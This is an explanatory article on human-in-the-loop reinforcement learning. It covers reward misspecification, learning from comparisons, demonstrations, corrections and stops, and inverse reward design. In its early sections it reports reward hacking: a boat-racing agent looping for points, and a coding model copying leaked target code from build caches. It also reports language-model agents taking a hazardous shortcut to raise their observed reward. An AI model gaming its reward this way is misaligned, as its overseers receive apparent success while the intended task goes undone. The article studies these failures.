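# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning: replacing hand-written reward functions with expert queries and evaluations

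## Why have a person judge the agent instead of writing its reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and a designer normally writes the rule that produces it. For many tasks, nobody can write a rule that captures what people want. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person scores, compares, corrects or answers questions about some of the agent's behaviour. This person is called the labeller, or the expert if the task calls for special skill. A training program turns the feedback into a signal the agent can learn from. Researchers have applied the approach to simulated agents, robots and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

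### Rewards, returns and a rug

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formal model, a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its current situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, sometimes partly at random. The reward function R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is one complete run of the agent, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory.

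The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory or segment. Many systems make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives h steps into the run by γ^h, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

The agent can use two more quantities, the action value and the advantage, to improve its policy. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The advantage of an action is its action value minus the average action value of the actions the policy would choose in that state. A positive advantage means the action is better than the current policy's average in that state.

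Suppose a robot has to cross a room, and its designer gives it 10 points for arriving and subtracts 1 for every step. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) gives a similar reward for the simplest grid-shaped test worlds. A short path takes 4 steps and crosses 2 cells of a rug, while a longer path takes 6 steps and avoids the rug. The room's owner would also subtract 3 points for each rug cell, but the reward function doesn't include that penalty.

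| Path | Steps | Rug cells | Return under the written reward | Return under the owner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 − 6 = 0 |
| Long | 6 | 0 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

If the robot starts with a policy that picks each path half the time, its average return under the written reward is 5. The first step of the short path then has an advantage of +1, and the first step of the long path has an advantage of −1. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, so the robot ends up walking on the rug every time. More training cannot fix this, because walking on the rug is the best possible policy under the written reward. Under the owner's reward, the average would be 2 and the advantages would be −2 and +2, so the same training procedure would lead the robot to walk round the edge.

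### How written rewards fail

The rug robot failed because its designer left something out of the reward function. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the same failure in a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty, just as the owner can add −3 per rug cell, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance. A reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment gives all the others a value of zero. The agent will then sacrifice them for even a tiny gain, such as the rug robot's two steps.

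In other tasks, the designer can state the goal but can't measure it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that should keep an office clean but has only a partial and imperfect view of it. If the designer rewards the robot for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by shutting off its camera. A robot that cleans more usually uses more cleaning supplies, but if the designer rewards it for using them, it can pour bleach down the drain. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* adds that a robot's reward may depend on an object's unknown position or the user's emotional state, which sensors don't report directly.

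OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that exploited a stand-in for its intended goal. The company trained the agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, timing each pass to hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish.

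Researchers call this reward hacking, and it also occurs in current language models trained with reinforcement learning. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write software features. In one early run, the model obtained the target code from copies left in places such as build folders and package caches in 12.33% of all trajectories in one coding environment. Among trajectories that earned any reward, the share was 42.84%. The team removed the leaks it had identified and protected the test files. This is a sound repair, but it depends on somebody noticing each leak.

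A model with broad knowledge of the world may still fail to account for a penalty missing from its reward function. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests language models in small grid worlds that keep two scores: an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden one, which measures what the designers wanted. In one world, a shortcut runs through a hazardous area, and all four models took it whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. Training smaller open models directly on the observed reward widened the gap. These models were competent enough at the start to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled into it before finding the safer one. Stating the goal in words helped only in part. In a boat-race world, an instruction to complete laps raised one model's hidden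 score from −9.06 to 21.96, where about 45 was possible.

Taking more care may not be enough, because even experts often write reward functions that don't match the task. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. In a separate study, they asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The reward function had just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, but 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose best policy departed significantly from the task.

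Booth and colleagues attribute many of these errors to experts tending to judge how good each situation was in itself, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over the whole run. If a designer rewards the agent equally for being hydrated and for being full, it walks to the water and keeps drinking. These specialists made mistakes with only four numbers, and a household robot or a car in city traffic leaves far more room for error.

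### Why demonstrations are not enough

A person who cannot write the reward function may still be able to demonstrate the task. OpenAI proposed learning from demonstrations for the boat race, since almost any human player would try to finish the course. The agent can copy the demonstrated actions or work out a reward function that would explain them.

In imitation learning, where a robot copies an expert, errors compound. A robot that drifts slightly off the demonstrated path has no example to follow, so its next action is likely to be worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies machines that choose quantities such as forces and angles. It proves that if the expert and the copy both follow smooth, deterministic policies, there are tasks in which the copy's error when it acts exceeds its error on the expert's data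 by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves.

For discrete choices, such as words or chess moves, the growth is at most polynomial rather than exponential. In the same paper's simulations, robots did better when they committed to several actions at a time or drew their actions from a diffusion model, which generates outputs by gradually removing noise. The paper also proves that plain copying works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of situations. But where the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns from expert trajectories alone avoids the exponential growth.

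Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, but many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Suppose the owner demonstrates the long path. With a penalty of p per rug cell, the short path returns 6 − 2p and the long path returns 4, so the long path is better whenever p is greater than 1. The demonstration therefore fits a penalty of 1.5, 3 or 300 equally well. The difference is harmless in this room, but in a room where avoiding two rug cells takes 5 extra steps, a robot that inferred a penalty of 1.5 would cut across the rug and one that inferred 3 would go round.

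*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward function with the same value everywhere fits any demonstration, because it makes every behaviour optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. It also shows that if a demonstrator's choices include some randomness, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by seeing the demonstrator act on the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. But real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, and the model's description of the situation always misses some factors the expert cared about.

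Even a flawless record of what people do may be the wrong thing for an agent to learn from. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 people drove in a simulator and later rode as passengers in simulated autonomous cars, one of which reproduced their own driving without their knowledge. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, and to believe that the style they preferred was theirs. The sample was small and consisted of students, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, an agent that inferred its reward from these people's driving would have learned a driving style that many of them did not want.

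People cannot demonstrate some of the behaviour they want from an agent. A person has no natural way to steer a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one, and an agent that learns only from demonstrations struggles to surpass the demonstrator. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) designed the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot produce it. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips by spending less than an hour answering 900 questions about which of two short clips looked better.

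### From a few answers to a reward for every step

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward at every step, and a person cannot supply that many. At 3 seconds of human attention per step, a training run of 10 million steps would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired took between 3 and 5 seconds to answer an average question, so 3 seconds is at the low end.

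To get around this, researchers ask a person about a small part of the agent's behaviour and fit a learned reward, or reward model, to the answers. The reward model, usually a neural network, estimates the reward function and can score every step with very little computation. Christiano and colleagues needed answers about less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. To teach an agent to drive level with the other cars in the game Enduro, they used about 1,300 questions over 4 million frames of play, or roughly one question for every 3,000 frames.

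Most systems of this type repeat the same loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the training program stores the trajectories.
2. The program chooses a query, a question about some of that behaviour. Often it shows two segments as video clips and asks which is better.
3. The labeller answers.
4. The program adjusts the learned reward to fit all the answers so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the learned reward, and the changed policy produces new behaviour to ask about.

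For the rug robot, the loop might begin with a learned reward that matches the designer's and scores the short path 6 and the long path 4. The program shows the owner a clip of each, and the owner picks the long path. This contradicts the scores, so the program changes the learned reward until the long path scores higher. The program can't tell from one answer why the owner chose that path, and the learned reward might now favour long paths in general. A second query, between two paths of equal length of which only one crosses the rug, would show whether the rug was the reason. The owner never has to assign a number to crossing the rug, or even to have thought about the rug before seeing the robot walk on it.

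The system that Christiano and colleagues built ran the agent, questioned the labeller and fitted the reward at the same time, so the agent kept practising while the labeller watched clips. Repeating these steps matters more than running them simultaneously, because an improving agent reaches situations that no earlier answer covered, where the learned reward is unreliable. When the researchers asked all their questions at the start of training, agents playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

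*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes this approach, learning the reward from the user's feedback and then training the agent on it, as a general way to build agents that act as their users intend. Kaufmann and colleagues note that it lets developers test the learned reward separately from the policy and lets the agent keep learning from trajectories that nobody has judged. However, the agent now maximises an estimate, which can be no better than the judgements behind it and which the agent can exploit much as the boat exploited the game's score.

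### The names of the field

Several names for this work overlap. The broadest is human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, count human involvement in developing, training, evaluating and deploying an agent, and conclude that all reinforcement learning qualifies. Interactive reinforcement learning, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi use the term, covers methods in which a person adjusts some part of the learning algorithm, such as the reward function, the policy, the agent's exploration or its estimates of future reward. Preference-based reinforcement learning relies on relative answers, such as comparisons and rankings. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning, as Amodei and colleagues use the term, describes an agent that sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or runs but has to do well on all of them.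 Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, began as another name for preference-based reinforcement learning, and many people still use it to mean training an agent on a reward learned from comparisons, especially for language models. Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF more widely, as any method in which human feedback defines the agent's objective. Their definition includes preference-based and semi-supervised work, along with corrections, advice about actions and plain language. Usage still varies, and the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which many authors cite as the origin of modern RLHF, describes its method as learning from preferences.

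## What can a person tell a learning agent, and what does each answer reveal about the reward?

The owner of the rug robot taught it by choosing between two clips. The owner could also have scored a single clip, steered the robot round the rug by hand, pushed it aside, switched it off or said "Avoid the rug." Each answer carries information about the reward the owner has in mind, but in a different form, so a training program needs a rule for interpreting each one.

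### Six attributes of an answer

Kaufmann and colleagues classify answers by six attributes, including the number of behaviours the labeller judges at once. A labeller who rates one behaviour at a time has to apply the same unwritten standard to every clip, while a labeller who compares two clips can judge each against the other. Ranking five clips gives the program more information than choosing between two, but it takes more thought.

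Answers also differ in how much behaviour they cover, from a single action to a whole run. A longer stretch gives the labeller more context, but the program has to work out which of the many actions led to the judgement, a problem called credit assignment. Judging each step separately avoids this problem but is tedious. Guan and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, compromised by asking about single steps but taking a batch of them from the same run, so labellers could see each step in context.

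A labeller can judge what the agent does, improve on it, or demonstrate the task. Demonstrations take more skill than judgements but usually contain more information. Kaufmann and colleagues call an improvement made after the run a correction and one made during the run an intervention. Robotics papers often call a push that redirects a moving robot a "physical correction", but by these definitions it is an intervention.

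A labeller can judge a particular behaviour ("that run was bad") or a feature of behaviour ("walking on the rug is bad"). Programs learn more easily from judgements about features, but someone must first find features that matter to the task and that a person can judge.

Some answers are explicit messages to the agent, while others are by-products of something else the person is doing. Someone who switches off a robot in a panic wants to prevent an accident, but the robot can still learn from being switched off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this idea to the state of a room before the robot arrives. If a carpet on a convenient route is still pristine, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot can infer that it should too.

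The last attribute is intent. A labeller may want to evaluate behaviour, instruct the agent or describe the task. A person with "literal intent" is pursuing a goal without trying to teach. This matters because people may act differently when they teach. Kaufmann and colleagues report Milli and Dragan's finding that a program that treats someone who is only doing the task as a teacher performs worse than one that treats a teacher as someone only doing the task.

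The table describes the main kinds of answer using the six attributes. The same attributes apply to demonstrations, although Kaufmann and colleagues treat these separately, as a way to learn an initial reward that other answers then refine.

| Kind of answer | Behaviours judged at once | Stretch of behaviour | Labeller's part | Subject | Explicit? | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, or a verdict of good or bad | 1 | Any | Watches | Behaviour or features | Yes | Evaluate |
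| Comparison or ranking | 2 or more | Any, usually a segment | Watches | Usually behaviour | Yes | Evaluate |
| Marks of progress within a run | 1 | Segment | Watches | Usually behaviour | Yes | Evaluate |
| Correction or intervention | 1 | Whole run | Shares control | Behaviour | Usually | Usually instruct |
| Demonstration | 1 | Any, often a whole run | Acts | Behaviour | Yes | Instruct |
| Sentence | 1 | Any | Watches | Behaviour or features | Yes | Describe |
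| Hand-written reward | Usually several | Usually a whole run | Watches | Features | Yes | Describe |
| Stop command | 1 | Whole run | Watches | Behaviour | No | Literal |
| Facial expression or gesture | 1 | Segment | Watches | Behaviour | No | Literal |
| Feature trace | 1 | Segment | Acts | Behaviour | Yes | Describe |
| Judgement of similarity | 3 | Any | Watches | Behaviour or features | Yes | Describe |

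Marking progress helps when runs start from situations too different for a labeller to compare sensibly. In one version, the labeller watches a recording and draws a curve with the mouse to show how the reward should rise and fall. In another, the labeller marks when the agent moves towards or away from the goal. Labellers who do this may concentrate on short actions that are easy to judge and neglect longer-term progress.

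Two rows in the table don't concern the reward directly. To give a feature trace, a person demonstrates a movement in which one quantity steadily rises or falls, such as the distance to a fragile object. The program learns to measure that quantity but needs other answers to learn how much it matters. To judge similarity, the labeller sees three trajectories and decides which of two is more like the third. Kaufmann and colleagues also class stop commands as a supplement to other answers, because they are infrequent and don't show what the agent should have done instead.

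Language is the most flexible form of input. Some programs only extract the sentiment of a remark and treat it as praise or blame. In other systems, a language model reads the remark and rewrites the reward function as code. The survey cites Sumers and colleagues, who found that instructions tend to work better for agents with little autonomy, and descriptions of the desired outcome for agents with more.

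### Who starts the exchange, and what makes an answer good?

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and offers a broader classification with nine dimensions. Five of them largely match attributes in the table: intent, explicitness, the number of behaviours, the length of behaviour and the level of abstraction. The level of abstraction also covers remarks about the labeller, such as "My eyesight is bad, so I may confuse small objects." A program can't turn such a remark into a reward, but it can use the remark to decide how far to trust other answers.

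The four remaining dimensions are about the exchange between person and machine:

- **Engagement** is whether the labeller volunteers an answer or responds to a query. If people can comment whenever they like, their silence may mean that they approve.
- **Actuality** is whether the answer concerns behaviour the labeller has seen or only imagined. "You made the carpet wet" is about an observed event, while a demonstration shows something the agent has not done.
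- **Choice set size** is the number of possible answers, from two buttons to the endless variety of pushes a person could give a robot arm.
- **Exclusivity** is whether the answer is the agent's only source of reward or one of several, such as the opinions of other people in the household.

Metz and colleagues also propose seven measures of quality. Two describe the labeller's experience. Expressiveness is whether people can say what they mean, and ease is how little time and thought this takes. Definiteness is how well the system records an answer and the labeller's uncertainty about it. Context independence is how little an answer depends on circumstances such as the behaviour the labeller saw just before. The other three concern learning. Precise answers stay the same when the program repeats the question, unbiased answers have no systematic error, and informative answers give the program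 new information about the reward.

No kind of answer does best on every measure. Metz and colleagues expect demonstrations to be more expressive than comparisons but less consistent, because a demonstrator chooses from a vast range of actions and may choose differently next time. They base this on the literature and on reasoning about each format, so it is a hypothesis for experiments to test.

### Every answer as a choice

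Jeon and colleagues offer a single formula for systems that accept several kinds of answer, in place of a separate method for each. They treat every answer as a choice that the person made, perhaps without thinking of it as one, because it was roughly the best available option under the reward they had in mind.

The formula requires two things. The choice set C contains all the answers the person could have given. The grounding function ψ maps each of them to a trajectory, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or a push. If R is a candidate reward function and G(c) is the return, under R, of the trajectory ψ(c), the probability that the person gives answer c is:

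P(c | R, C) = exp(β × G(c)) / Σ exp(β × G(c′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in the choice set. If an option maps to several possible trajectories, G is their average return. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher return. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. At β = 1, an option whose return is 2 points higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be chosen. As β grows very large, the person always picks the best option, so the true reward must give the chosen option at least as high a return as any other.

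Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by assuming that a person's choices fall short of the best option by a fixed amount on average. Of the many probability distributions that fit this description, the exponential one has the greatest entropy, so using it adds no further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. For a choice between two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which most systems use when they fit a neural network to comparisons.

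The choice set and grounding differ from one kind of answer to the next:

| Answer | Choice set | Trajectory each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on the screen | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the point the push moved it to |
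| Stop command | Stopping the robot, or doing nothing | Stopping: the run so far, then standing still until the end. Doing nothing: the planned trajectory |
| Sentence | Every sentence the person might have said | Any trajectory that fits the sentence, all equally likely |
| Hand-written reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | The trajectories the agent would follow under that reward in the training environment |

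How much a robot learns from a push depends on how it interprets the push. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot's arm down because it is carrying coffee too high above the table. The robot can change the rest of its current trajectory in response to the push without learning anything about the person's objective. If it instead treats the changed trajectory as evidence of what the person wants, it needs fewer pushes before it follows the path they have in mind.

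### What each answer reveals about the rug

Suppose the robot's program specifies 10 points for arriving and −1 for each step, but not how much the owner minds the robot crossing the rug. The program assigns a 50% probability to each of two possible rewards for crossing the rug, 0 and −3 points per cell. Let β = 1.

The owner sees clips of both paths and picks the long one. If the rug cost is 0, the long path returns 4 and the short path 6, so the chance of this answer is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁶), or about 0.12. If the cost is −3, the short path returns 0, and the chance is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰), or about 0.98. Bayes' rule weights each candidate cost by the chance of the answer under that cost, so the probability of −3 becomes 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or 89%.

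Now suppose the owner sees no clips. The robot sets off on the short path, and the owner switches it off after one step, before it reaches the rug. Standing still adds nothing to the return, so stopping gives a return of −1. If the rug penalty is 0, continuing would have returned 6, and the chance of a stop is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁶), or about 0.0009. If the penalty is −3, continuing would have returned 0, and the chance is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰), or about 0.27. Seeing the stop therefore raises the probability that the penalty is −3 to 99.7%.

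The next table gives the same calculation for other answers. The calculations for the demonstration and the push include a third path, which takes 5 steps and crosses one cell of the rug. The sentence "Cross the room" fits the short and long paths equally well.

| Answer | Alternatives | Chance if rug cost is 0 | Chance if rug cost is −3 | Probability of −3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the long path | The short path | 12% | 98% | 89% |
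| Demonstrates the long path, or pushes the robot onto it | The short path, or the path that clips the rug | 9% | 87% | 91% |
| Stops the robot after one step | Letting it take the short path | 0.09% | 27% | 99.7% |
| Lets the robot take the short path | Stopping it after one step | 99.9% | 73% | 42% |
| Says "Avoid the rug" | Saying "Cross the room" | 27% | 88% | 77% |

The stop is the strongest evidence in the table that the owner objects to the robot crossing the rug, even though an owner who objects would usually not bother to stop it. Stopping the robot forfeits the 10 points for arriving, which an owner with no objection would almost never do. Silence is weak evidence that the owner doesn't object. If the robot crosses the rug three times and the owner never stops it, the probability of −3 falls to 28%. Both results depend on the owner watching and knowing where the robot is heading.

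The idea of learning from a stop comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which mathematically models a robot that can either act without asking or let a person switch it off. If the robot is uncertain about what the person wants and the person is fairly rational, the robot has an incentive to leave the switch working. Jeon and colleagues extended the model from a single decision to a whole trajectory.

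*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) models stopping differently, assuming that the chance of a stop rises with the return the agent has lost so far by choosing worse actions than it could have. If the rug cost is 0, the short path is the best one and the robot has lost nothing, so the chance of a stop is exactly zero. A single stop would then rule out that cost completely, even if the owner had pressed the button by accident, whereas the choice formula allows for some error.

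The sentence is weaker evidence than the comparison because its alternative, "Cross the room", is vaguer and would still have sent the robot round the rug half the time. The calculation includes what linguists call pragmatic reasoning, in which the listener considers what the speaker could have said instead. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water." A robot that stands still obeys this instruction, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

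One demonstration moved the probability slightly further than one comparison because it ruled out two alternatives at once. With unlimited, error-free answers, however, comparisons reveal more. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that all comparisons together leave fewer possible reward functions than all demonstrations or all corrections. Demonstrations only show that the best trajectory beats others from the same starting point, whereas a labeller can compare any two trajectories. For instance, the owner would never demonstrate an 8-step detour, because the 6-step path is better, but could still prefer that detour to the short path. That preference would mean the rug penalty is more than 2 points per cell, while the demonstration shows only that it is more than 1.

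Baur and colleagues used computer-generated answers in a grid world to examine what each kind of answer reveals about the reward. Demonstrations made the reward clear along the demonstrated path but left it uncertain in much of the grid. Comparisons gave information about more of the grid but could lead to high reward estimates for places that the agent merely passed through often. Ratings reliably identified the goal but revealed little about its surroundings, and stops identified the bad regions.

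### A written reward is also evidence

A hand-written reward function can also be treated as evidence. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat it as an observation about what the designer wanted, made with particular environments in mind, whereas the usual approach takes it as the definition of what the agent should do. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment where they test the agent, so such a reward reveals little about anything absent from that environment.

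In one example, a designer expects a robot to meet grass and dirt, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward function doesn't cover. A robot that optimises the reward as written drives straight through. But a reward with a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, where there was no lava, so the designer's choice of reward is no evidence that lava is harmless.

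The rug robot's designer wrote a reward with no rug penalty. Suppose the only alternative was a penalty of 3 per rug cell. If the designer tested the robot in a room without a rug, both versions would have produced the same path, so the probability that the designer actually values a rug cell at −3 stays at 50%. If the test room had the rug in it, the version without a penalty would have sent the robot across it. A designer who minded that would have had a 2% chance of choosing this version, compared with 88% for one who didn't, so the probability of −3 falls to 2%.

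These numbers lead to different behaviour. At 50%, the average rug penalty is 1.5 per cell. The short path then has an expected return of 3 and the long path 4, so the robot goes round the rug. At 2%, the short path's expected return is almost 6, so the robot crosses the rug. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more cautious planner, which avoids places where the plausible reward functions give different values. In their grid worlds, a robot with this planner avoided lava that its written reward had left out.

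The exact method takes a lot of computation. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that it requires the rewards the designer could have written and the agent's behaviour under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use an approximation. The program computes how the agent would behave in the training environment under the written reward and treats that behaviour as a set of demonstrations. The number of demonstrations increases with the designer's assumed reliability.

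Inverse reward design can protect an agent when the designer forgot a penalty, but only if the candidate rewards include that penalty. In the lava experiments, some versions of the robot had a direct indicator for lava, while others had to rely on raw sensor readings they had never seen during training.

### Combining answers of different kinds

The formula gives every answer a probability under each candidate reward, so a program can combine answers by multiplying those probabilities. The comparison was about 8.2 times as likely under a rug reward of −3 as under 0, and the stop was about 295 times as likely. Together, the two answers make −3 about 2,400 times as likely as 0, a probability of 99.96%. The program needs no separate rule for weighting a stop relative to a comparison, because β and the returns determine the weights.

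Multiplication is valid only if the answers are independent once the true reward is known, meaning that the reward can influence every answer but one answer can't influence another. If the owner gives the same answer to a comparison twice and the program multiplies both in, the probability of −3 rises from 89% to 98.5%. But if the owner was only repeating the first answer from memory, the second adds no evidence and the program becomes too confident.

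In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them, and the program combines these rewards as independent evidence about the true reward. The independence assumption is reasonable if the designer treats each environment separately, but a mistake carried from one environment to the next would be counted several times.

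A single physical correction often doesn't show everything a person wants. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. A person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm away from an obstacle moves it closer to the second and squeezes the bag, so the person then adjusts the second arm. A program that treats the first push as a complete statement of the person's wishes wrongly learns that they want the bag squeezed.

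Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of pushes. They add up the returns of the trajectories each push produces, giving more weight to later ones, and subtract a penalty for the person's effort. A candidate reward is likely if the actual sequence scores well compared with the best sequence the person could have given under that reward. In experiments with a simulated navigation task and a real robot arm, people conveyed their objectives better to this program than to one that treated each push separately or one that looked only at the final trajectory.

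Baur and colleagues tested multiplication on comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and stops together, again using computer-generated answers. They scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. With all four kinds of answer, the policies scored between 93.5 and 100 on six tasks. In a grid where rewards were rare, adding stops to ratings raised the score from 58.8 to 70.6.

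Using more kinds of answer did not always help. In a simulated moon landing, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, while all four kinds together scored 93.5. The combinations also had more answers in total than any single kind. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind on the continuous-control tasks, but in the grids, using only one informative kind was often better.

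The kind of answer a person chooses to give can also tell the agent something about the reward. If the owner could have pushed the robot onto the long path but switched it off instead, perhaps no path across the room was acceptable. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice and apply their formula to it, with the available kinds of answer as the options. A program that only multiplies the probabilities of the answers it receives does not use this evidence.

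### When the assumed options are wrong

All these calculations depend on the choice set. A comparison shows the options on the screen, which leaves little guesswork. For a demonstration, a push or a sentence, the choice set is implicit, so the program has to assume what else the person could have done. Suppose the owner demonstrates the long path because a chair hides the short one. With only one option, the owner would have taken the long path under either rug penalty, so the demonstration reveals nothing and the probability of −3 should stay at 50%. A program that assumes the owner saw both paths raises it to 89%.

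*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shopper never notices that the shop also sells a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

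In simulated grids containing lava, the researchers gave a simulated person one set of possible demonstrations and had the program assume another. They measured regret, the return the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the correct set. The median regret was zero for every type of error they tested, because the robot often ended up with the same best path anyway. A few cases were far worse. When the program omitted some of the person's real options and included a better one that the person didn't have, regret averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7.

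The worst outcomes came when the person had only bad options. In one case, both available routes ran through lava, and the person chose the slightly better one. In the set of options the program assumed, every other route was shorter and crossed less lava, so the person seemed to have picked the worst route on purpose. The program inferred that the person wanted long routes with plenty of lava, the opposite of the truth.

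Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, because this makes such reversals less likely. In their experiments, regret averaged only 0.23 when the program's set contained everything the person could do plus a better option they lacked. But a set can also be too large, as the peanut shopper example shows, and the experiments used small grids with mostly random choice sets, so the advice may not carry over to real people.

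A large choice set also makes the formula sensitive to how the program counts options. If the program lists ten versions of the short path that differ by a few centimetres, the formula predicts that someone who doesn't mind the rug will take one of them almost every time. The owner's same demonstration of the long path then raises the probability of −3 to 98% instead of 89%. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a remedy by Bobu and colleagues, whose model groups similar trajectories so that near-copies don't count as separate options. In their experiments, it matched people's answers better than the standard formula.

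For most real robots, a program can't list every alternative to a demonstration. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that there may be infinitely many, so a program usually can't apply the formula directly. Programs instead compare the demonstration with a sample of alternatives or approximate the sum in the denominator.

A wrong assumption about the choice set is easy to detect when a person does something outside that set, and the program can then fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues also propose that the robot check unlikely combinations of options and answers with the person. For example, the robot could ask the peanut shopper whether they had seen the other packet.

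## What happens when praise and blame train the agent directly?

A labeller who watches an agent live can press one key to praise it and another to scold it. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms often fail when they use these signals directly as rewards of +1 and −1, which is the most obvious approach. The algorithm adds up the rewards over a whole run, but people don't give praise with that total in mind.

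### Praise that keeps the agent from finishing

Suppose the owner wants the rug robot to take the 6-step path round the rug. The owner gives +1 for every step forward along the path and stays silent when the robot steps back. If the robot follows the path, it collects 6 points before the run ends. If it keeps stepping forwards and backwards instead, it collects a point every two steps, so it has 7 points after 13 steps and can continue forever. Without discounting, the policy that earns the most points therefore never crosses the room.

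Knox and Stone called this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). Other researchers call such loops positive reward cycles. They arise easily because people praise more than they scold. Of 46 people who had trained agents in earlier experiments, 45 gave more praise than blame in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight people whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game of Tetris gave more praise than blame.

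A lower discount factor γ makes circling less attractive, because distant praise counts for less. With γ = 0.9, pacing to and fro is worth 5.26 points to the rug robot and crossing the room is worth 4.69. With γ = 0.5, pacing is worth 1.33 and crossing 1.97. At γ = 0, only the next signal matters, so the robot always steps forwards.

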